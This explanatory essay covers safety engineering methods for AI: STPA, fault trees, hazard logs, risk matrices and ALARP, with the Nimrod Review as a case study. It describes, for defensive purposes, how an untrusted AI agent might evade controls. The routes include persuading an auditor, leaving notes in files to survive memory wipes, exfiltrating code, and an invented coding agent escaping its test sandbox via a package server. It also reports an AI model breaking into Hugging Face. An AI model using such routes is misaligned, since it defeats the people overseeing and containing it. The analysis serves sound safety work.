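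A hazard is a state to prevent, so its wording matters. "The model misjudges the title of an event" is a cause, and listing it as a hazard would discourage people from looking for other causes. "The agent behaves unsafely" is circular. "The agent can read private appointments" describes something the agent needs to do, so it cannot be a state to prevent. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards is probably too detailed.

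In step 2, analysts draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. The user instructs the agent and approves its proposals. The agent changes the calendar and sends email. The calendar returns every event to the agent with all its details, and the agent returns a question to the user. The drawing already shows a gap in the user's control, since the user approves the new time without seeing the email.

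In the third step, analysts look for unsafe commands. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, continues it for too long, or stops it too soon.

| | Agent emails the attendees | User approves the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Not given** | Bob goes to an empty room at noon | The clash remains |
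| **Given** | The email reveals the reason for the change | The user approves a message without having seen it |
| **Wrong time or order** | The email goes out, and then the calendar update fails | Approval comes after Bob has set off |
| **Wrong duration** | Does not apply to a single message | One approval also covers later changes |

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** Analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. The email might reveal the reason even if every part of the system is working, because the agent can see everything in the calendar, nothing marks which details are private, and polite emails normally include explanations. Analysts also consider correct commands that go wrong after the agent issues them, such as an email that sits in a queue until the afternoon.

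Doshi and colleagues derive requirements from the scenarios. Emails should contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and all attendees should promptly receive a notice after every change. A separate program would check each tool call, so that safety does not depend on the agent following the rules. When they built a mathematical model of the system and searched its possible sequences of steps up to a fixed length, they found leaks only when the rules were not applied. This result depends on private information being labelled correctly. They chose a narrow agent because it is hard to write precise requirements for a general-purpose one.

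### STPA on a frontier AI safety case

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a harder case, a safety case sketch that Tomek Korbak and colleagues published earlier that year. The sketch covers a model that an AI company uses in its own research but does not trust. Korbak and colleagues argue that safeguards would stop the model from stealing the company's code even if it tried. A weaker, trusted model and a second copy of the untrusted one monitor the work, a human auditor inspects anything suspicious, and software wipes the agent's memory between tasks.

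Mylius took a list of 18 hazards from an assumed threat model and concentrated on one, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. After mapping the controllers and listing unsafe commands, Mylius traced four of the commands back to possible causes:

- The team in charge of the safeguards detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because an important project is running. Security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers.
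- The memory wipe has a bug and leaves something behind, and nothing checks that the wipe worked.
- The agent persuades the auditor that a malicious piece of work is harmless. The auditor reads text the agent has written, may deal with the same agent for a long time, and has no one to check the decision.
- The agent makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit and uses them as notes to itself, which survive the wipe.

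Only the memory bug is an ordinary component failure. Mylius concludes that addressing these causes, which the original sketch did not make explicit, would strengthen the safety case.

This is a useful demonstration but a weak test of STPA. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be complete, so finding gaps in it was not hard. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time on the problem in an ordinary workshop, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same gaps. The hazards came from the assumed threat model, so the study shows that STPA can find new routes to a known hazard, but not that it can find new hazards. Some of the listed hazards, such as hiding data in innocent-looking output, are arguably just ways of sending data outside. The company was also hypothetical, so the study cannot show how often these problems would happen. Even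 so, the delayed shutdown is a plausible problem that no test of the model would have revealed.

Cost is a common objection to STPA. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in existing services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If that judgement is right, the pilot took little work for its benefit. But the judgement was made in hindsight, and someone who co-wrote the report on the pilot also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

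Carlucci and colleagues later analysed a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. One of the unsafe commands they identified is an order to stop an agent, given only after the agent has done harm, because approval takes too long or the alert is waiting in a queue. This worry is realistic because Anthropic and OpenAI had both described monitoring that examined an agent's session only after it ended, so a warning could arrive after a reviewer had accepted the code.

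Carlucci and colleagues also checked the published documents for missing controllers. They found someone with authority to widen a model's deployment temporarily, but no one with matching authority to narrow it. They then looked at how ordinary work could weaken good safeguards, and noticed that a reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation along with its code. Even a careful reviewer may then check whether the code fits the explanation and miss what else the code does. They did not confirm that any of these problems occurs in a real company, and they expect other analysts to produce a different list from the same documents.

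### What AI companies describe instead

According to Mylius, companies' frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. The companies also use threat modelling to work out how someone might misuse a model, and then test whether the model has the abilities needed to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists expert consultation, forecasting and threat modelling among its examples of current practice.

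Workshops are useful because, for example, a virologist may name an obstacle to making a weapon that no safety engineer would think of. But nobody can tell from a workshop's notes what the participants forgot to discuss, whereas an omission in an STPA table leaves an empty cell.

The tests are limited in a different way, because they don't measure risk directly. Touzet and colleagues describe a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its output. A high score on a virology test, for example, doesn't show who would use the model, what else they would need, or which safeguards they would have to get past. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and give less systematic attention to the tools, access and settings that determine what it can do in practice.

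Risk modelling is meant to fill in those steps. Analysts write out a path from a hazard to a harm, including the event that starts it, the conditions it needs, what people and machines do, and each barrier that might hold or fail. They then estimate how likely and how severe the outcome is. Writing out the path helps them find hazards even without the estimates, because they can ask at each step what else could lead to it.

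Analysts can work in either direction, and in an event tree they work forwards. Touzet and colleagues start one with the release of a model that writes very convincing phishing messages and has weak safeguards. They then ask whether anyone adapts it for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. Each answer opens a new branch, and the branches end in anything from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

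In a fault tree they work backwards from the harm and join the causes with AND and OR. For the stolen code in Mylius's example, a simple tree would be:

*code leaves the company = the agent tries to send it AND (the monitors miss the attempt OR the auditor is persuaded OR the shutdown comes too late)*

Engineers use the term "minimal cut sets" for the smallest combinations of events that produce the harm. This tree has three, each pairing the attempt with one failure of the defences. Better monitors would address only one of these pairs.

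Carlucci and colleagues doubt that this approach suits loss of control over AI. A fault tree needs an identifiable trigger, and there may be none if oversight erodes gradually. They also see no sound basis for numerical estimates, because there is no agreed way to break the problem into steps and no such catastrophe has happened. Touzet and colleagues think rough estimates with stated uncertainty are still useful. The disagreement matters more for rating risks than for finding them, since a fault tree can reveal a missing barrier without numerical estimates.

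### Why tests of a finished model are not enough

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches the kind of argument a developer might make for a current model. The argument is that the model is safe enough to deploy because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and the evidence is that it stays below certain capability limits in tests.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York have arguments like this in mind when they complain that safety cases concentrate on the release decision. They do not want a separate safety case for pre-training either, because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at the next. They also reject the suggestion that a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for weak models. If anything, a more capable model needs a more careful organisation. More broadly, they worry about "paper safety", in which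 staff write a safety case to justify a decision managers have already made.

A developer who draws the calendar agent's control structure before the agent is finished can see that it receives the title of every event when it mostly needs the times, and can change the tool before anyone relies on it. Testing the finished agent will reveal the leak only if the tester happens to try an embarrassing appointment.

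Buhl and colleagues would probably accept this, because they recognise that developers in some industries begin a safety case before building the system and update the case throughout the system's life. They used deployment only as their main example.

### The case for a short list

Buhl and colleagues considered only catastrophic risks, partly because companies' frameworks do the same. This focus makes sense because experts on biological weapons or cyberattacks have limited time, some catastrophes are irreversible, and a list of 500 hazards can make the five that matter easy to miss. Mylius agrees that if threat modelling has already found hazards of particular concern, preventing those should come before attempting full coverage. Mylius also cites the Nimrod Review, a British inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft in Afghanistan, as a reason to keep safety analysis focused on action.

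Feakins and colleagues ask how a severity limit should apply to a flaw that can cause both small and large harms. If training has given a model a slightly wrong goal, is that a hazard only once it could kill thousands of people or cost billions of dollars, and who decides? The same flaw might make a chatbot flatter a user but cause a disaster in a model that runs a power grid.

The argument for a short list is persuasive for deciding where to spend months of analysis, but much weaker for leaving hazards off the first list, because adding a line takes a few minutes. STPA allows for this distinction because the team maps the whole control structure once, then investigates in depth only the unsafe commands that could lead to the losses it cares about most.

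### Looking for hazards nobody has listed

One approach is open-ended red teaming, in which testers work without a list of things to look for and try to make a system misbehave. Few companies clearly commit to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's internal effort at 10%, because the company described a strong network of expert testers but did not commit them to looking for new kinds of risk.

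Developers can also look for hazards in each part of the control loop. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) gives prompts about AI for each part, including the controller's decision process and beliefs, its sensor feedback, and delays. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for loss scenarios, partly so that a reviewer can see which ones are missing. People who never use the product are also worth asking, since they may have a stake in it, as Bob does in the calendar agent.

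Published lists of AI risks and databases of past incidents are useful for checking a team's own list of hazards, but they are a poor substitute for it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a published list can look complete when it is not, and that voluntary incident reports over-represent events that attracted publicity.

Language models can suggest hazards quickly. Carlucci and colleagues used one to propose loss scenarios and another to group them, but caution that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged requests to the model, instructions that changed between runs, and a tampered system description that biased the results. A team that uses such a tool should record the model version, the instructions and the input.

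A hazard list can show that the search was too narrow. If every entry describes something the model can do, and none mentions a tired reviewer, a late alarm or a permission that nobody withdrew, the team has probably copied its capability tests. If every entry involves a failure, the team has not considered accidents in which everything works as designed. If the list exactly matches the company's capability thresholds, the team probably did not look beyond them. A list that covers only hazards after public release would have had no entry for the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Incidents that match no entry are the clearest sign of a narrow search, but by then the harm may have happened.

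An easier check is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose each finds 20 hazards and only five appear on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's hazards, which suggests that each team finds about a quarter of all the hazards. The total would then be around 80, and the teams have found 35 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards. If the lists share 18 entries, the same arithmetic gives a total of about 22, and the teams have found nearly all of them. This larger overlap is reassuring only if the teams have different backgrounds, since two teams of virologists will list similar virus hazards and may both overlook the shutdown procedure.

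## Keeping a hazard log

A hazard log is a list of hazards that a team keeps current, with a record of what people have decided and done about each one. Without updates, the list goes out of date as soon as the team starts to act on it. One engineer adds a filter, another drops a feature, a test reveals a new way for the product to fail, and six months later nobody knows which hazards still need work.

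Two defence documents explain how to keep a hazard log. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) is a procedure for teams that buy and support military equipment. The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012, amended 2023), better known as MIL-STD-882E, uses the American term for the log, "hazard tracking system". Both documents are meant for equipment such as ships and aircraft, but very little of what they prescribe is specific to such equipment.

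### What the log contains

The British log opens with a description of the system, its scope of use, its safety requirements and the scale for rating risks. It then has separate lists of accidents and hazards, a short statement of the system's current level of risk, and a journal. The accident list includes any accident that could conceivably happen, even if it never has.

The log lists accidents and hazards separately because one hazard can lead to several accidents, and several hazards can lead to the same accident. A control measure may also act on many hazards. In the ammonia warehouse, a corroded valve and a pipe within reach of forklifts could each cause a leak that poisons staff, and the same gas detector protects against both. If the detector is found to be too slow, the team can follow the links in the log to the hazards it has to reassess.

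The US standard requires every programme to record eight things: the hazards, the accidents they could cause, the risk ratings, the measures considered, the measures chosen, the status of each hazard, proof that the measures reduced the risk, and each decision to accept a risk. A contract can also require Task 106, an optional part of the standard that adds fields to this list. Thacker's (2012) conference talk on these requirements, *MIL-STD-882E*, lists ten additions, including the cause, the operating mode, the person who must act and the version of the hardware or software. The version matters a great deal for AI because a filter that protects one release of a model may be missing from the next.

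Each hazard has several risk ratings. The initial rating is a fixed baseline, and the target rating is the level the manager plans to reach. An event rating gives the risk for one test or release, based on the version in use at the time. Comparing the three shows how much of the planned risk reduction has been achieved.

Thacker recommends describing a hazard by its source, mechanism and outcome. "A cut from bare skin touching a sharp edge" is a better entry than "sharp edge" because an engineer can see from it that either the skin or the edge should be covered. Similarly, "jailbreaks" is a poor entry for a chatbot. A better one would be that the model can explain how to make a nerve agent (source), a user splits the request across several innocent-looking chats (mechanism), and the user obtains working instructions (outcome). An engineer can see from this that a filter that checks one chat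 at a time will not be enough.

### Who writes in the log, and when

Under the British procedure, one administrator, who works for the project's safety engineer or safety manager, adds, edits and closes entries. Everyone else has read-only access, so a team under pressure can't quietly improve the recorded status of its own hazards.

At an AI developer with hundreds of researchers, a single administrator could become a bottleneck. The company can avoid this by letting anyone propose an entry through a simple form, so that the administrator only has to check the wording, look for duplicates and enter it. AI agents now do much of the work at these companies, and an agent with write access to the log could alter the evidence about itself. Letting only the administrator edit the log prevents this, though the rule was probably not written with AI agents in mind. A company might reasonably also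 stop an agent from reading the log while it is being tested, because some open entries will describe gaps in the agent's containment.

The journal records the log's history: the date it began, every entry since, and references to the analyses and committee minutes behind those entries. The US standard likewise calls for a record of each change to any part of an entry. A reader can then find out when a rating fell from High to Medium and on what evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that the log could come up in legal proceedings and asks for accurate, attributable records. The prospect of legal proceedings may also tempt staff to leave out awkward facts, which is another reason for the administrator to work for the safety manager rather than the product team.

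Four kinds of event require an update:

- Staff identify a new hazard or possible accident, either through analysis or because the design, a procedure or the operating environment has changed.
- A relevant incident happens, including during a test.
- Staff learn something more about a hazard or incident already in the log.
- Someone issues or reissues a safety document.

A safety committee also reviews outstanding entries at regular intervals. US military contracts can require Task 107, a periodic report on newly recognised hazards, significant changes in the control of known ones, and progress on each measure. The report also covers changes in cost or schedule that affect the safety work, which is useful because a team that has lost half its engineers will probably miss its safety deadlines too. A developer that updates its models every few weeks would do better to tie these reports to releases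 than to fixed dates.

### Closing entries and counting measures

Staff never delete a hazard from the British log. If a hazard no longer matters, they close the entry, mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and give the reason. Suppose a developer closes the hazard "the model runs harmful code it has written" because its product can only chat. A year later, another team connects the model to a computer. If the old entry is still there, the team can see that the reason for closing it no longer applies.

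A hazard stays open until someone confirms that every measure against it is complete. The UK Ministry of Defence's guide *Hazard Log* suggests a status field to show whether an entry is new, is waiting for this confirmation, or has a risk that is as low as reasonably practicable. In the ministry's example, an entry has to wait because one measure depends on an operating procedure that won't be written until long after the team identifies the hazard. The ministry does allow the armed forces to declare a risk low enough while measures are outstanding, but only in exceptional cases and under strict guidelines. An AI company should be wary of copying this exception, because a rival's product launch can easily feel like an emergency.

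For the same reason, reports from the log must separate the measures that are in place from those that staff are only planning or considering. For example, a filter due in June offers no protection until then. The US standard also requires staff to check both that a measure exists and that it works.

The UK Ministry of Defence assigns an owner to each control measure, but the hazard itself has no owner other than the person with overall authority over the project. Most hazards need several kinds of measures, and no one person can deliver them all. For example, the contractor may have to change the design while the training authority rewrites a course and the users adopt a new routine. Each owner could do their part without anyone noticing that the measures together fail to control the hazard, so an AI developer would be wise to also name the person with overall authority in every log entry.

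### An illustrative entry

The company and dates in this example are invented. To find out how well its coding agent can hack, the company puts it in a test environment, a network of deliberately weak computers, and tells it to break into them. The agent needs software libraries, so the environment has one outside connection, to a package server that fetches them from the internet. The log entry covers the possibility that the agent gets out of the environment, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

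The ratings use the US standard's four levels of risk: High, Serious, Medium and Low.

| Field | Content on 2 March |
|---|---|
| Reference | H-014 |
| System and version | Test environment 6, coding agent 3 |
| Mode | Hacking tests |
| Hazard | The agent has hacking tools and a connection to the package server (source). It uses the server to reach computers outside the test environment (mechanism) and breaks into them (outcome) |
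| Possible causes | The server forwards requests that it should refuse; a tester leaves a real password in the environment; the agent treats every computer it can reach as a target |
| Linked accidents | A-03, intrusion into another organisation; A-05, theft or damage inside the company |
| Safety requirement | Test traffic stays inside the test environment |
| Initial risk | Serious |
| Target risk | Medium |
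| Risk of current tests | Serious |
| Control measures | M-21 to M-24 |
| Method of checking | Inspect the firewall; try to reach a decoy computer outside |
| Status | Open, measures outstanding |
| Risk acceptance | Head of research, until 30 June, only for tests that a person watches |
| Supporting documents | Hazard analysis of 24 February; test plan 8 |
| Journal | 2 March: administrator opens H-014 after a proposal from the test team |

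The measures have their own table, because each one has an owner and a status that changes over time.

| Measure | Owner | 2 March | 10 April | 3 June | 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-21: firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except to the package server | Network lead | In place | In place, ineffective | In place, now blocks everything | In place, works |
| M-22: instructions list the permitted targets | Test lead | In place | In place, ineffective | In place | In place |
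| M-23: local store of libraries replaces the package server | Platform lead | Planned for 30 June | Planned for 29 May | In place, works | In place, works |
| M-24: monitor ends the session if the agent contacts an outside address | Security lead | Planned for 15 March | In place, too slow | In place, works | In place, works |
| M-25: browser shows only saved copies of web pages | Browser lead | | | Planned for 1 July | In place, works |

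The first revision, on 10 April, followed an incident the day before. The agent had asked the package server for an address unrelated to software libraries. The server forwarded the request, and the agent got into an employee's computer on the office network. The monitor ended the session six minutes later.

The firewall had worked as designed, allowing traffic to the package server and blocking everything else, but this did not control the hazard. The administrator marks it as ineffective, links the incident report to the entry, schedules the local store of libraries a month earlier and raises the risk of current tests to High. The initial rating stays at Serious so that later readers can see the first estimate was too low.

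The head of research accepted the risk when it was rated Serious, but has not accepted it at High. Under the US standard, when experience shows that a risk is greater than people thought, somebody with the right authority has to accept the revised risk. Nobody does so here, so the hacking tests stop.

**Second revision, 3 June.** The local store is now working, and nothing in the test environment needs the internet. The administrator lowers the risk of ordinary tests to Medium, the head of research accepts it, and the tests resume.

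The same day, another team asks to give the agent a web browser so that it can read technical manuals. A browser gives the agent a new way out, so the log needs an update even though there has been no incident. The administrator adds the browser to the possible causes and creates measure M-25. Tests with a browser get their own rating of Serious and may not start yet. This is a typical case where it helps to have software that can hold several ratings and acceptances for one hazard, as Thacker advises. The administrator also discovers that the firewall has had no owner for three weeks, because the network lead changed jobs in May. The new network lead now takes it over.

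To justify closing the entry on 17 July, the company might point out that the agent has completed 200 test sessions since June without escaping. That is weak evidence. If the sessions are independent, 200 successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an escape rate of up to about 3/200, or 1.5%. At 10,000 sessions a year, that rate would mean 150 escapes a year. The agent may also have had no reason to leave during the tests.

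Better evidence would come from trying to make the measures fail:

- An engineer from outside the test team inspects the network and finds no route from the test environment to any other network.
- Human testers, and the most capable agent the company has, try to reach the decoy computer through the library store, the browser and the system for exporting results. The testers tell the agent to get out by any means. Every attempt fails.
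- In a staged escape to an outside address, the monitor ends the session within five seconds with no human help.
- Each owner confirms in writing that their measure is permanent and that someone will check it after every change to the environment.

The head of research then accepts the Medium risk that remains for both kinds of test, and the administrator closes the entry. The closing note lists the versions it covers and the changes that would reopen the entry: a new tool, a new network connection, or an agent more capable than the one that tried to get out. The administrator cannot mark the hazard as eliminated, because the US standard reserves that rating for hazards that are no longer present. Training and warnings cannot justify the rating, and the instructions in M-22 were only a warning to the agent.

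### Other records that resemble a hazard log

AI companies keep or publish several records that overlap with a hazard log. Comparing what each would contain about the invented escape is the easiest way to see how they differ.

| Record | Contents relating to the escape | When staff or software add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | The hazard, its causes, the measures and their owners | From five weeks before the escape until after closure |
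| Activity log | Every request the agent sent, with the time | Continuously |
| Incident database | What happened on 9 April and why | After the escape |
| System card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards) | Perhaps a paragraph on the agent's hacking ability | When the company releases the model |
| Risk Report | The effect on the company's estimate of overall risk | At intervals |

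The hazard log is the only one of these in which staff could have written about the escape in March and assigned someone to prevent it. The others are still necessary. Without the activity log, for example, nobody could have worked out how the agent got through the package server.

Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, which together would form a very ambitious activity log. Its safety policy calls the goal an "eyes on everything" state, with all the logs in one place. AI would search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

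A good search of activity logs would be valuable. It might have flagged the strange request to the package server within seconds, and in a large company many hazards will first show up as odd patterns that no one was looking for. But an activity log records only what has already happened, so it doesn't show events that could still occur, a measure that is three weeks late, or who accepted a risk. Someone at Anthropic still has to turn each finding into a hazard log entry with an owner.

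Developers also need to protect the logs from the models whose work they record. Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers carefully check whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. This is especially important if the AI that searches the logs is a copy of the AI that produced them.

### What AI companies publish

Feakins and colleagues think frontier AI developers are already well placed to keep hazard logs, because they publish test results, write about safety concerns, and describe potential risks and safeguards in system cards. Much of the material for a log does already exist, and a team could start one by copying the risks and safeguards from its last system card.

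The published material covers some of the log's fields better than others, though. It is strongest on hazards and measures, at least for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover residual risk more fully than a system card does. Feakins and colleagues see the acceptance of residual risk as implicit in much of what developers publish. A log needs to record that acceptance explicitly, with a name, a date and the version of the system.

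Anthropic also separates planned measures from active ones to some extent, with plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and active measures in its Risk Reports. But a reader cannot look up a single hazard, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and find which measures are in place, which are planned and who is responsible for each.

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are weakest on the history of each hazard. None commits the company to recording when a hazard opened, why its rating changed or who closed it. A Risk Report describes the position at the time of publication, much like the dated snapshots that the British procedure calls Hazard Log Reports. Anthropic's policy ends with a changelog going back to September 2023, which is a good record of changes to the company's rules but does not track individual hazards.

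Any of these companies may have an excellent hazard log that outsiders have never seen. The British procedure opens the log to project staff, auditors and regulators, but does not require anyone to publish it. AI companies also have good reason to keep their logs private, because a list of open security hazards would help attackers. The lack of a public log is therefore not evidence of bad practice. But the public has to take the company's word unless the company lets an auditor read the log and report on whether staff keep it properly.

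### The Nimrod

A company can record a hazard and still fail to act on it before it kills people. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

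The aircraft's safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005, was supposed to find exactly this kind of danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems handed over its work with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The groups overlapped, since H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, was in both.

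The word "Open" was therefore accurate. Anyone who read the entry two years before the crash could have seen that nobody had dealt with the hazard. But at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them.

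The ministry's team then made things worse by resolving the outstanding hazards on what the review calls an unrealistic basis. It rated H73 as "Tolerable" even though the entry was unfinished. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and the review considers that this should have been a wake-up call. Today's procedure would require the log to be updated after such an incident.

BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings, apologised, and said it had already improved its procedures. The review concluded that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the loss. This conclusion is more convincing than most of its kind, which inquiries often reach in hindsight, because the analysts had already given the fatal hazard a number.

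According to the review, so many people approved work they had not read because of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, as it had flown successfully for 30 years. To people who believe that, a hazard log is just paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that none of the staff at the Nimrod's home base had helped to prepare the safety case and very few knew it existed, although aircrew and mechanics knew the aircraft best. An AI developer may feel the same confidence about a model that has served millions of people for six months without a disaster, and the staff who review its outputs every day are the most likely to know if that confidence is misplaced.

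Haddon-Cave also relays a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly. A safety case may claim that the company has acceptably controlled all identified hazards and refer the reader to the hazard log, when the reality is less straightforward. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes a related fault, in which safety cases contain plenty of evidence but don't explain how it supports the claim of safety. A log supplies evidence for a safety case but cannot replace the argument. Whoever approves a release should see the number of open and unclassified hazards on the first page and read the most serious entries in full.

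### Vague entries, stale owners and duplicates

Vague entries are the first sign of decay to look for in a hazard log. If an entry just says "agent misuse", two engineers testing it will probably test different things. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that poorly defined hazards are very hard to tidy up later, because staff must justify every change to the record. It is usually better to close the vague entry and open several precise ones that refer back to it.

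If the log includes completion dates, it is easy to detect when a measure's listed owner is out of date. The date passes without an update, and when the administrator writes to the owner, the person who replies doesn't know about the measure. AI companies reorganise their teams frequently, so it helps to assign each measure to a post as well as a person and to compare the log with the staff directory every week. In the illustrative entry, the firewall had no owner for three weeks, which a weekly comparison would have reduced to one week at most.

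Duplicates appear when several teams report the same hazard in different words. The usual sign is two entries that list the same accident and most of the same measures but have different ratings. A team may then close one entry and believe it has solved the problem, while the other contains the evidence that it has not. In the British procedure, staff therefore check each new hazard against existing ones. They should merge two entries only if the source, mechanism and outcome all match. An agent that escapes through a package server and one that escapes with a stolen password cause the same accident, but a better firewall may stop only the first.

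The dates can also reveal wishful thinking. If someone lowers a risk rating before the measure meant to reduce the risk is in place, they have treated a planned measure as a working one. If staff close many hazards in the week before a launch, they may have worked hard to finish the measures, or they may have closed the hazards just to meet the launch date. The evidence attached to each closure should show which happened.

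## Rating risks and deciding who may accept them

In the invented log entry H-014, a company rated its coding agent's escape from a test environment as Serious, then High, then Medium. These ratings come from a table in MIL-STD-882E, the US military's safety standard, where they determine who may accept the risk.

### The risk matrix

Under the US Department of Defense standard, analysts rate severity first. They assign an accident to the most severe category for which it meets any one of the criteria.

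| Severity | What the accident could cause |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
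| Negligible | A lesser injury, minimal environmental damage, or a loss under $100,000 |

Analysts then choose a probability level, using real failure rates if they have them and short verbal descriptions if they don't. The first column here shows example figures from an appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
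| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A probability such as 1 in 1,000 is meaningless without a unit such as per flight hour, per year or per product lifetime, so each programme must write down its definitions. The verbal descriptions of likelihood also differ between one item and a fleet. An accident rated Remote is unlikely in the life of one aircraft but can reasonably be expected somewhere in the fleet. A model with millions of users is more like the fleet, so a team that imagines a single conversation will rate the likelihood of an accident too low.

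The more serious the rating, the more senior the person who must accept the risk. A separate Pentagon instruction sets the ranks. The programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks, an executive who oversees several programmes may accept Serious ones, and only the head of acquisition for the whole service may accept High ones. The programme manager has a budget and a deadline to meet, and so has a motive to accept too much risk. Serious and High risks also need the formal agreement of a representative of the people who will be exposed, who must be equal in rank to the accepting official. These steps must be completed before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

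An AI developer could not adopt the matrix unchanged. The Catastrophic column starts at one death, so it would include both a fatal fall from a ladder and an engineered pandemic. The standard allows tailored scales with formal approval, and a developer would need several more columns for more severe harms. The Remote row is also very wide, covering accidents whose probabilities differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

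Risks can also add up without anyone accepting the total. Suppose a log has fifty unrelated hazards, each with a 1 in 1,100 chance per year of a $5 million loss. Each is Medium, and the programme manager can accept them one at a time. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is more than 4%, which would be High if anyone rated it as a single risk.

### Rating the escape before and after the fixes

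The ratings in H-014 could have come from these invented figures. The company plans 10,000 test sessions a year. It assumes that one escape in 200 would cause $1 million to $10 million of damage, which counts as a Critical accident.

| Date | Escapes per session | Escapes per year | Yearly chance of a Critical accident | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, first estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 200 | Occasional | Serious |
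| 10 April, after the escape | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 20 | Probable | High |
| 3 June, after the fixes | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 4,000 | Remote | Medium |

The local library store and the faster monitor make an escape less likely to happen or to last, but the severity stays Critical because an agent that did escape could still do that much damage. The company could reduce the severity by testing a weaker agent, though it would then learn less about the strong one.

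The three rows also rest on very different evidence. The first is a guess, the second is based on one escape in about a thousand sessions, and the third is a guess about measures that nobody has yet seen fail. Whoever accepts the Medium risk in June should know about these differences.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", so rating a risk on the matrix does not show whether they have done enough. Engineers describe a risk that meets this test as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway gave way. The court held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate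 to the risk, and must prove that they are.

Suppose an ammonia leak in the warehouse would kill two people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. An automatic valve would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. Over twenty years, the valve would prevent 2 × 0.0009 × 20 = 0.036 deaths on average. If the company values preventing one death at £2 million, the valve is worth £72,000. If the valve costs £150,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company still has to install it because a cost of about twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the valve costs £2 million, nearly 28 times the benefit, the company could probably refuse.

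The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, sets no fixed ratio of cost to safety benefit, but expects a bigger one where the risk is higher. It also treats some risks as intolerable in all but exceptional cases. Its guideline limits are a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public.

This rule is attractive for an AI company because a team can't stop work as soon as a risk drops into a lower box. If a cheap filter would reduce a Medium risk further, the company must add it. The rule is harder to apply to catastrophes. A measure that cuts the chance of ten million deaths by one in a million prevents ten deaths on average, which at £2 million each justifies spending £20 million, even before any allowance for disproportion. But nobody can measure such a small reduction in the chance of something that has never happened. A company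 that doesn't want to spend the money can dispute the estimate, though the British rule would at least require it to make its case.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

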